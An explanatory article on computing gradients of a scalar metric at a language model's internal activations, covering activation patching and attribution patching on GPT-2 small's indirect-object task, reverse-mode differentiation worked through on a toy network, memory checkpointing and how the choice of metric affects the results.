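# Gradients of a scalar metric at a model's internal activations

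## The model run, the metric and the gradient

The gradient of a scalar metric at an internal activation is the rate at which the metric would change if that activation changed slightly. The metric is a single number that a researcher chooses to summarise a neural network's output, and the activation is one of the network's intermediate values. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these gradients to estimate which parts of a language model contribute to a particular prediction. They compute the gradients with automatic differentiation, the same procedure used to train networks. Training needs derivatives with respect to the weights, which are the parameters the network learns. Here the weights stay fixed, and the derivatives are with respect to the activations they produce on one particular input. Nanda stresses this difference in *Attribution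 Patching*.

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. A typical question is which of the values computed along the way mattered for that result. Predicting this word is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because the correct word is the name of the person who receives the object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated over 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because an answer there counts as correct only if the right name scores above every other word.

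### What happens during a run

A run is one forward pass of a fixed model on a fixed input, together with all the intermediate values it produces. Each of those values, whether a number or a vector, is an activation.

The store sentence enters GPT-2 small as 14 tokens, the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that a language model handles as units. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Then come 12 blocks in sequence. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither layer replaces the vector at a position; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all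 the layers so far. In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, block $l$ performs two additions at token position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The subscript $\le i$ means that an attention layer uses only the current position and earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention can move information about the second "John" from token 10 to token 14, where the model predicts the next word.

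An attention layer consists of heads that operate in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to $i$, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

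An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs. MLP layers typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which gives 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

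Normalisation layers rescale the input to each attention layer and each MLP. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend on the whole vector, so changing one entry of the input slightly changes the other entries of the output. A final normalisation layer follows the last block, and the unembedding matrix then turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token.

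### Addresses

An address identifies one activation in a run. It consists of a layer, a named site in that layer, a token position and, where the site has finer parts, the number of a head, neuron or feature. TransformerLens is an open-source library that exposes a model's internal values, and its guide, *The Hook System*, gives the residual stream after block 5 the name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. That name plus "last token" is a full address, and in GPT-2 small it identifies one vector of 768 numbers. The library counts blocks from zero, so block 5 is the sixth. Its newer default naming scheme calls the same site `blocks.5.hook_out`, so older scripts need a compatibility setting.

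| Activation | Site name (older scheme) | What the address still needs | Size in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `hook_embed` | position | 768 numbers |
| Query | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | position, head | 64 numbers |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | head, query position, key position | 1 number |
| Weighted average of values | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | position, head | 64 numbers |
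| MLP neuron | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_post` | position, neuron | 1 number |
| Residual stream after the block | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | position | 768 numbers |

The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many researchers therefore describe the vector using directions learned from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. Its encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ approximately as a weighted sum of learned directions, $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. An SAE feature is one of the directions $d_i$, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it is active at that token. *Gemma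 Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, each with between about 16,000 and a million features.

Once an SAE is part of the run, its features have addresses too. In SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual of a library for working with SAEs, an address combines a site, such as `blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post`, with a token position and a feature number. The SAE's rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, so the library has an option to add the error back, which keeps the model's output unchanged. A feature with an address may still not mean anything useful. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, found SAE features no better than the raw entries of hidden vectors for locating the variables that a task depends on.

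### The metric and its gradient

GPT-2 outputs about 50,000 logits at the last token, but the gradient must be taken of a single number, called the metric and written $M$. For the store sentence, the metric is usually the logit difference at the last token, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when "Mary" is the more probable of the two. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Nanda favours the logit difference partly because it cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as parts of the model that only detect that a name should come next. Other metrics, such as the probability of the right name, can give different gradients on the same run.

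Now take an activation $a$ at some address and imagine nudging it. The weights stay fixed, everything computed before $a$ keeps its value, and everything downstream of $a$ responds. The gradient of $M$ at $a$ is the rate at which $M$ changes per unit of nudge, in the limit of very small nudges. If $a$ is a vector, each entry $a_k$ has its own rate, and the gradient is the vector of those rates. For a small change $\delta$,

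$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}\,\delta_k$$

If the gradient at a neuron is 0.2, raising the neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.002, counting the effects through all later heads and MLPs. If the gradient is −0.2, the same increase lowers the logit difference by about 0.002. A gradient of zero means that a small change from the present value has no effect on $M$ to first order, though a large change might still affect $M$ a lot. The gradient is specific to a particular run, and the same neuron can have quite a different gradient on another sentence because the downstream operations are nonlinear.

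### Clean runs, corrupted runs and activation patching

A more direct way to learn whether an activation matters is to replace it and see how the output changes. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Zeroing also removes everything the activation encodes, including the language of the text, its grammar and the names in it. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a second run, on an input that differs from the first only in the detail under study.

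In Nanda's example the clean run uses the store sentence as given. The corrupted run uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". The metric stays the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in both runs, so a model that does the task scores positive on the clean run and negative on the corrupted one. The experiment then goes like this:

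1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and note $M$.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen address overwrite the activation with the stored clean value. All later operations proceed from the new value.
4. Subtract the $M$ of step 2 from the $M$ of step 3. The difference is the effect of the patch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every address of interest.

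Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position of GPT-2 small. In the early layers, the patch at the second mention of a name ("John" in the clean sentence, "Mary" in the corrupted one) moves the metric. After a fairly sharp transition at layers 7 and 8, the patch at the last token moves it instead. The information seems to go directly from one position to the other. Patches at tokens before the second mention have no effect, because those tokens are the same in both sentences and later tokens cannot influence them.

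Such a result is evidence only about the difference between the two sentences. It does not reveal anything the model does identically in both runs, such as detecting that a name is due, so the choice of corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can find. Nanda's pair changes both the name of the indirect object and its position in the sentence, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists alternatives, including one that swaps "John" and "Mary" throughout, which changes the indirect object's name but not its position.

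Patches can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the activation is necessary for it. Suppose a component C works only if two earlier components, A and B, both carry the clean information. Restoring A alone then achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back and corrupting A alone does no harm. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss important components.

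### The cost of patching everything

Each patch needs its own forward pass for every pair of sentences. With 14 tokens and 12 blocks, the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 168 addresses, few enough to try them all. Its 144 heads have 2,016 addresses and its neurons have 516,096, even though the sentence is short and the model is tiny by present standards. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron addresses for Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

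One backward pass gives the metric's gradient at every activation. It starts from the metric and works back through the operations of a single run using the chain rule, the rule for differentiating nested functions. Nanda estimates that this takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Attribution patching multiplies these gradients by the differences between clean and corrupted activations to estimate the effect of every patch at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take roughly as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, some 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch coarsely first and subdivide only the places that matter.

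The gradient estimate takes less computation than patching but is less accurate. A gradient describes how the metric responds to a very small change in an activation, whereas a patch makes a finite change, and the metric may not change linearly between the original and patched values. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes the method's errors, which can be large, to this curvature.

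## How one backward pass gives the gradient at every activation

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation when applied to a training loss, computes all of these gradients in one backward pass. Training software computes the activation gradients as a step toward computing the weight gradients, but normally discards the activation gradients afterward.

The method is older than its use in neural networks. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how much a rounding error at each step of a long calculation would change the final result, which requires the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, traces several independent inventions, including one by Gerardi Ostrowski, who had used the idea about five years earlier for models of chemical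 processes. According to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015), Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first automatic implementation in 1980, and David Rumelhart and his co-authors made backpropagation famous in 1986.

### From the metric back to the activations

However large the model, a run is a sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with a simple derivative of its own. Reverse mode combines these derivatives in four steps:

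1. Run the model forward. The software records each operation, its inputs, and whatever its derivative will need later. An operation that squares a number, for example, has to save that number.
2. Set the derivative of the metric with respect to itself to 1. This is the seed.
3. Go through the recorded operations in reverse order. At each one, multiply the gradient at the output by the local derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes with one input while the other inputs stay fixed. The product is a contribution to the gradient at that input.
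4. Wherever several operations used the same value, add up their contributions.

The record from step 1 is the backward graph. *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the manual of the deep-learning library PyTorch, explains that PyTorch rebuilds this graph on every run, so the graph contains only the operations executed in that run.

Write $\bar v$ for the gradient of the metric at a value $v$. Steps 3 and 4 then amount to one formula, the chain rule on a graph:

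$$\bar v_j = \sum_{i} \bar v_i \, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial v_j}$$

The sum runs over every value $v_i$ that the model computed directly from $v_j$. Because the pass runs in reverse order, it has already computed the gradient at each of these $v_i$ when it reaches $v_j$, so every term in the sum is available.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The toy network has a single input $x$ and four lines:

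$$r_0 = x, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(r_0 - 1), \qquad r_1 = r_0 + 2a, \qquad M = r_1^2$$

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network is a simplified transformer block. Its residual stream is a single number, $r_0$ before the MLP and $r_1$ after it, and the MLP has only one neuron, $a$. On the clean run $x = 2$, so $r_0 = 2$, $a = 1$, $r_1 = 4$ and $M = 16$. The backward pass goes as follows.

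| Value | Local derivative | Gradient of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | (seed) | 1 |
| $r_1$ | $\partial M/\partial r_1 = 2r_1 = 8$ | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| $a$ | $\partial r_1/\partial a = 2$ | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| $r_0$, direct path | $\partial r_1/\partial r_0 = 1$ | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| $r_0$, through the neuron | $\partial a/\partial r_0 = 1$ | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| $r_0$, total | | 8 + 16 = 24 |

A small increase in $r_0$ confirms the total gradient. Raising $r_0$ by 0.01 to 2.01 raises the neuron to 1.01, $r_1$ to 4.03 and $M$ to 16.2409. The gradient predicts that $M$ will rise by 24 × 0.01 = 0.24, and it actually rises by 0.2409. The extra 0.0009 comes from the curvature of the square.

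The 24 at $r_0$ is a total derivative, because it includes the changes in the neuron and everything else downstream. If the neuron were frozen at 1 while $r_0$ rose from 2 to 2.01, $M$ would rise by only about 0.08. That rate of 8 is the direct derivative. The formula $M = (r_0 + 2a)^2$ can hide the difference, because differentiating it with respect to $r_0$ while treating $a$ as a separate variable gives 8. An ordinary backward pass returns 24, so getting 8 requires a stop-gradient on the neuron.

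Gradients at successive depths overlap for the same reason. Raising $r_0$ by 0.01 raises $r_1$ by 0.03, and 8 × 0.03 is 0.24 again. The scores at $r_0$ and $r_1$ measure the same effect, so adding them gives twice the actual change. Adding the neuron's share overcounts further, because 0.16 of the 0.24 already passes through the neuron. In a real model, summing residual-stream scores over all layers counts the same effect once per layer. Scores for different token positions at the same depth do not overlap in this way, so their sum gives the first-order effect of changing all those positions together.

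Other inputs give other gradients:

| Input $x$ | $a$ | $r_1$ | $M$ | Gradient at $r_1$ | at $a$ | at $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean run) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 (corrupted run) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $x = 0.5$ the neuron is off, but its gradient is 2 because raising its output would still raise the metric. The neuron contributes nothing to the gradient at $r_0$, since a small change in $r_0$ leaves it off. On the corrupted run every gradient is zero, because the square has zero slope at $r_1 = 0$ and the backward pass multiplies every upstream gradient by that slope. Even so, setting the neuron's output $a$ to its clean value of 1 would raise $M$ from 0 to 4.

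### Why the pass does not have to list the paths

The 24 is also a sum over paths. Multiplying the local derivatives along $r_0 \to r_1 \to M$ gives 8, multiplying them along $r_0 \to a \to r_1 \to M$ gives 16, and there are no other paths. Griewank calls the general version of this rule Bauer's formula. It helps explain what a gradient includes, but it is impractical for computing one in a deep network because the number of paths typically grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, and a path at a single token position can go through or skip each one. That gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths, even without distinguishing heads, neurons or other positions. The backward pass adds up all contributions at a value before continuing backward, so it handles each operation only once.

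### Vectors and the residual stream

The operations in a language model take vectors to vectors. If an operation turns a vector $u$ of $n$ numbers into a vector $y$ of $m$ numbers, its local derivatives form an $m \times n$ table called the Jacobian, $J$. Multiplying by the local derivative and adding up then becomes

$$\bar u = J^{\top} \bar y$$

This product is the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP. Every activation $u$ in the run has a gradient $\bar u$ with as many entries as $u$. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes these gradients as the hidden states of the backward pass.

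Software rarely builds the Jacobian. It has a short routine for each type of operation that computes the product directly. For a multiplication by a weight matrix, $y = Wu$, the routine multiplies $\bar y$ by $W^{\top}$. For a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, it multiplies each neuron's incoming gradient by the slope at that neuron. The Jacobian for the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 small MLP would have 9.4 million entries, all but 3,072 of them zero, while the routine does 3,072 multiplications. For a softmax with outputs $p_k$, the gradient at input $k$ is

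$$p_k\Big(\bar p_k - \sum_j p_j \bar p_j\Big)$$

which is close to zero for every input when one output is close to 1. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token therefore has almost no gradient at its queries and keys, even if a large change to them would redirect the head.

Addition has the simplest routine: it copies the gradient unchanged to each of the inputs. Because every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, this gives the backward pass a regular form. Write $g_i^l$ for the gradient at the stream $x_i^l$ after block $l$ at position $i$. The two additions in each block become, in reverse,

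$$g_i^{\text{mid}} = g_i^{l} + \left(\frac{\partial\, \text{MLP}_i^l}{\partial x_i^{\text{mid}}}\right)^{\!\top} g_i^{l}$$

$$g_j^{l-1} = g_j^{\text{mid}} + \sum_{i \ge j} \left(\frac{\partial\, \text{Attn}_i^l}{\partial x_j^{l-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_i^{\text{mid}}$$

with the normalisation layers counted as part of the attention layer and the MLP. In each line the first term is the gradient copied straight down the stream, and the second is the part that passes through the layer. The toy network follows the same pattern with single numbers: $8 + 2 \times 8 = 24$.

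He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this recursion for image classifiers. They used it to argue that very deep networks with such additions are trainable because the copied term reaches every earlier layer at full strength, however small the weights. To test this, they multiplied the copied stream by 0.5 at every step of a 110-layer network, which makes the copied term shrink exponentially with depth. One version of the altered network failed to train, and another had an error of 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the original.

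For the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in a language model, the gradient just before the unembedding is the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". Because of the copied term, this vector is also one component of the gradient at the last token in every earlier layer, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Katz and colleagues make a similar point about the usual training loss, where the starting vector is a weighted sum of token embeddings dominated by that of the target word.

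### Tokens after the metric's position

The sum in the attention line covers only positions $i \ge j$, because attention in these models is causal. Suppose the metric comes from the prediction at token 10 of the 14-token store sentence. At the top of the model, the gradient is zero at every position except 10. In the recursion, the gradient at token 12 depends only on the gradients at tokens 12, 13 and 14, which are all zero, and the same holds in every block below. Tokens 11 to 14 therefore have a gradient of exactly zero throughout the model.

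This is a useful check on code. If the gradient is non-zero at a token after the metric's position, either the metric depends on a different token from the one intended or the attention is not causal.

Some zeros at earlier tokens are equally uninformative about the task because they follow from the architecture. With the metric at token 14, the stream after the last block has a non-zero gradient only at token 14, because no later attention layer can move information from other positions. The last MLP also has zero gradient at tokens 1 to 13 on any input, so the top row of a heat map is always empty at those tokens.

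### Why the metric has to be a single number

A backward pass computes the rate at which one output changes with each entry of each activation. If the output were the full list of about 50,000 logits, each entry would have about 50,000 rates, and computing them would generally take a separate backward pass for each logit. For one layer and token position in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the complete table would have about 38 million numbers.

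Griewank shows by example that no method can avoid this in general. The example function computes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector of $n$ numbers, applies a sine, and multiplies the result by a fixed vector of $m$ numbers. Evaluating it takes about $n + m$ multiplications, but its Jacobian has $nm$ entries that are usually all different, so just writing them down takes far longer than evaluating the function.

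A backward pass can start from a vector output if it is seeded with a vector of weights. It then returns the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs, so choosing the seed amounts to choosing a scalar metric. For example, a seed of +1 on the logit of "Mary", −1 on the logit of "John" and 0 elsewhere gives the gradient of the logit difference. Some code defaults to a seed of all ones, which gives the gradient of the sum of the outputs, though that may not be the metric of interest.

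### Forward mode

Automatic differentiation can also run in the same direction as the model, which is called forward mode. The user picks one value, gives it a rate of 1, and computes each later value along with its rate of change with respect to the chosen value. On the clean run of the toy network, a rate of 1 at $r_0$ leads to 1 at $a$, then $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$ at $r_1$, then $8 \times 3 = 24$ at $M$. This matches the backward pass but gives the gradient only at $r_0$. The gradient at $a$ requires a second forward-mode pass that starts with a rate of 1 at $a$.

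For the store sentence, the residual stream after each of the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small has 129,024 entries in total, and forward mode would need a separate pass for each entry. Reverse mode gives the gradients for all of them, and for every head and neuron, in one backward pass. Forward mode is better for measuring how one nudge affects many outputs, such as how adding a particular vector to the stream would shift all 50,000 logits. It also takes less memory. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library from Google that offers both modes, forward mode computes the rates as it goes and doesn't need to store anything for later.

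Baydin and colleagues timed three ways of computing the full gradient of a thermodynamics formula with 50 inputs. Reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and finite differences, where each input is nudged separately and the result measured, took 28.6 times as long.

### What a backward pass costs

Baydin and colleagues give the standard result that computing a gradient takes less than 6 times as many operations as computing the function, and typically 2 to 3 times as many. The bound does not depend on the number of activations. We can see where the typical figure comes from in a single multiplication. Computing $y = uv$ takes one multiplication, and the backward pass takes two more, $\bar u = v\bar y$ and $\bar v = u\bar y$, for a total of three. Three is also the exact ratio Griewank gives for calculations made up only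 of additions and multiplications, counting just the multiplications. This agrees with Nanda's estimate that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

Attribution can take less compute than a full backward pass if it doesn't need gradients for the weights. In most of a transformer's multiplications, one factor is a weight, and skipping its gradient halves the backward work for that multiplication. This saving doesn't apply when attention multiplies queries by keys or attention weights by values, because both factors are activations.

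Measured ratios are often higher. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that a full gradient usually takes as much computation as 4 to 5 function evaluations. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), which describes a differentiable rewrite of an ocean and sea-ice model, reports 0.92 seconds per simulated step with the gradient and 0.196 seconds without it, a factor of 4.7. That figure includes recomputing the forward pass to save memory.

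Second derivatives can take much more computation than first derivatives. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* that computing the full table of second derivatives takes on the order of $n$ times as much computation as the function, where $n$ is the number of inputs, although multiplying that table by one chosen vector still takes little computation.

### Memory and checkpointing

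Memory is often a tighter limit than time. A run with gradients has to keep each layer's values until the backward pass returns to that layer, rather than discarding them once the next layer has used them, so memory grows with the depth of the model.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out what a transformer layer must save during training. The list includes the inputs to the matrix multiplications, the queries, keys and values, the attention patterns, and the inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function and to the normalisation layers. With 16-bit numbers the total per layer is

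$$34\,sbh + 5\,as^2b \ \text{ bytes}$$

for $s$ tokens, $b$ inputs processed together, a residual stream of width $h$ and $a$ attention heads. For GPT-2 small on the 14-token sentence this comes to about 4.5 megabytes over all 12 layers. On 1,024 tokens it comes to about 1.1 gigabytes, and 70% of that is the second term, which grows with the square of the length because an attention pattern has an entry for every pair of tokens. These figures are somewhat high for attribution, since they include the random masks of dropout, a training technique that researchers switch off when they analyse a model.

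Checkpointing saves memory by recomputing some layers' values during the backward pass instead of storing them all. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that divides the network into segments and stores only the values at the boundaries. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the software runs that segment forward again from its boundary to recover the values inside. A network of 100 equal layers in 10 segments then needs room for about 20 layers' values at a time instead of 100, because it holds the ten boundaries and the inside of one segment. In general, memory for $n$ layers grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, in exchange for one extra forward pass. On a 1,000-layer image network, Chen and colleagues cut memory from 48 to 7 gigabytes.

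If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, checkpointing's extra forward pass should add about a third to the running time, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40% in their training runs. They avoided most of this overhead by recomputing only the part of attention whose storage grows with the square of the sequence length, which uses a lot of memory but is quick to recompute. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) points out that checkpointing does not make the gradients less accurate, because the results are numerically equivalent with and without it.

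### Kinks, jumps and branches

The chain rule requires every operation to have a derivative at its input in the run. ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope switches from 0 to 1. In the toy network this happens at $x = 1$, where the neuron's input is 0, $r_1 = 1$, and the gradients are 2 at $r_1$ and 4 at $a$. A small decrease in $r_0$ changes $M$ at a rate of 2 and a small increase changes it at a rate of 6, so no single gradient at $r_0$ is right for both.

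PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero, so they compute a gradient of 2 at $r_0$. According to PyTorch's documentation, where a convex function has a kink, the library uses the slope closest to zero among the lines that touch the graph at that point without going above it. For ReLU, these slopes range from 0 to 1. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, which can turn all upstream gradients into infinities or invalid numbers.

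A fixed convention for each operation can give a wrong derivative even where the function as a whole is smooth. For example, $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t)$ always equals $t$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but at $t = 0$ a library assigns slope 0 to both ReLUs and returns 0. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a remedy that Yurii Nesterov developed in the 1980s. It fixes an ordered list of directions in advance and uses the slope on the side they point to at every kink. If the direction is increasing $t$, the first ReLU has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, so the rule returns the correct derivative of 1. Standard libraries set the slope at each kink separately, which does not guarantee a correct derivative.

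How often this matters depends on numerical precision. In exact arithmetic, the weights for which the convention makes any difference form a set of measure zero, so a random choice of weights almost surely avoids them. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of rounding in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. They ran 1,000 random networks, each with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, on a standard set of handwritten digits and compared the gradients for slopes of 0 and 1 at the kink. With 64-bit numbers, none of the networks showed a difference. With 32-bit numbers, 40% did on at least some of the data, and with 16-bit numbers all of them did, because coarser rounding produces more exact zeros. The affected batches were rare, but their gradients changed a lot. GPT-2's MLPs avoid this problem because they use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Many sparse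 autoencoders do use ReLU, so inserting one into a 16-bit run reintroduces the kinks.

Jumps and branches cause a different problem, because the backward pass does not detect them. A step function has slope zero on both sides of the step, so no gradient passes through it, even when a slightly larger input would flip its output. Likewise, no gradient passes through the condition of an `if` statement in the model's code, or through the choice of which values to keep when a rule keeps only the ten largest in a list. The resulting gradient is correct for small changes that leave the choice as it was, but it does not reflect what would happen if the choice changed.

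## Choosing the metric to differentiate

The choice of metric can change which parts of a prompt appear to matter. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, scored the prompt tokens of 120 questions using three metrics, the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the word the model had produced, and kept everything else the same. The three rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means an identical order.

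A metric computed from the model's output affects the backward pass only through its gradient at the logits. Below the logits, the pass applies the same vector-Jacobian products for every metric. A two-word vocabulary is enough to show how the gradient at the logits differs between metrics. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of $p = 0.999$ and "John" the remaining 0.001, so the logit of "Mary" is about 6.9 higher than that of "John".

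| Metric | Derivative at the logit of "Mary" | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | $1 - p$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Loss (minus log-probability) | $-(1 - p)$ | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Probability | $p(1 - p)$ | 0.25 | about 0.001 |
| KL divergence from the run's own output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle rows follow from a general formula in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025). If the metric is any function $f$ of the right word's probability $p_y$, then

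$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = f'(p_y)\,p_y\,(\delta_{iy} - p_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of word $i$, and $\delta_{iy}$ is 1 for the right word and 0 for all others. Only the factor $f'(p_y)\,p_y$ depends on the choice of $f$. On a single run, then, probability and log-probability give gradients that are exactly proportional and rank the activations identically. Nguyen's rankings for the two could differ because the scores came from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over many blended inputs, each with its own $p_y$. Numerical error may have contributed too, since Nguyen found the method far from exact on this model.

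### One logit or a difference of two

The simplest metric is the logit of the correct word. Its backward pass starts from that word's unembedding vector. The attribution method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sends this vector backward through a simplified version of the model.

A single logit is a problematic metric because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet a component that did this would get a high score. Heimersheim and Nanda call the metric somewhat unprincipled but find that it tends to work in practice, and they suggest centring the logits so that they average zero.

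A logit difference avoids this, because shifts common to the two words cancel. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 3 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the". A component that adds 1 to both names raises the logit of "Mary" by 1, its log-probability by 0.37 and its probability from 0.49 to 0.71, but the logit difference between the names stays at 3. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference for this reason. The difference in log-probabilities equals the logit difference, because both words share the normalising term.

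In a logit difference, the second word should be the alternative the research question is about. To study a model's mistakes, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) subtracts the logit of a plausible alternative from the logit of the wrong token the model preferred. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers, so it subtracts the mean logit of the other nine.

A logit difference can rise because the right word's logit rises or because the wrong word's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this produces false positives when patching into a corrupted run. The model strongly favours the wrong name in that run, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output also raises the difference. Looking at the two logits separately helps. With gradients this takes one extra backward pass, since the gradient of the difference is the gradient of one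 logit minus that of the other.

### Probability, log-probability and loss

Probability is easy to interpret, but it responds unevenly to the logits. In the two-word case, adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but one of 0.99 to only 0.9986. Each component adds to the residual stream, and therefore approximately to the logits, so its apparent importance under this metric depends heavily on what the rest of the model contributes.

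Zhang and Nanda found a case where using probability as the metric hides real components. GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the right name less likely in the indirect-object task. On their corrupted sentences, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They called a head important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10 caused a fall of 0.022, so the probability metric missed it, although the logit difference detected both heads. When the corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, the right name's probability was only 0.0005 before patching, and the probability metric missed both heads.

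A gradient estimate has no such floor, so it can put a probability below zero. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.03 and a patch would lower its logit by 2, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.058, to -0.028. The true fall is 0.026.

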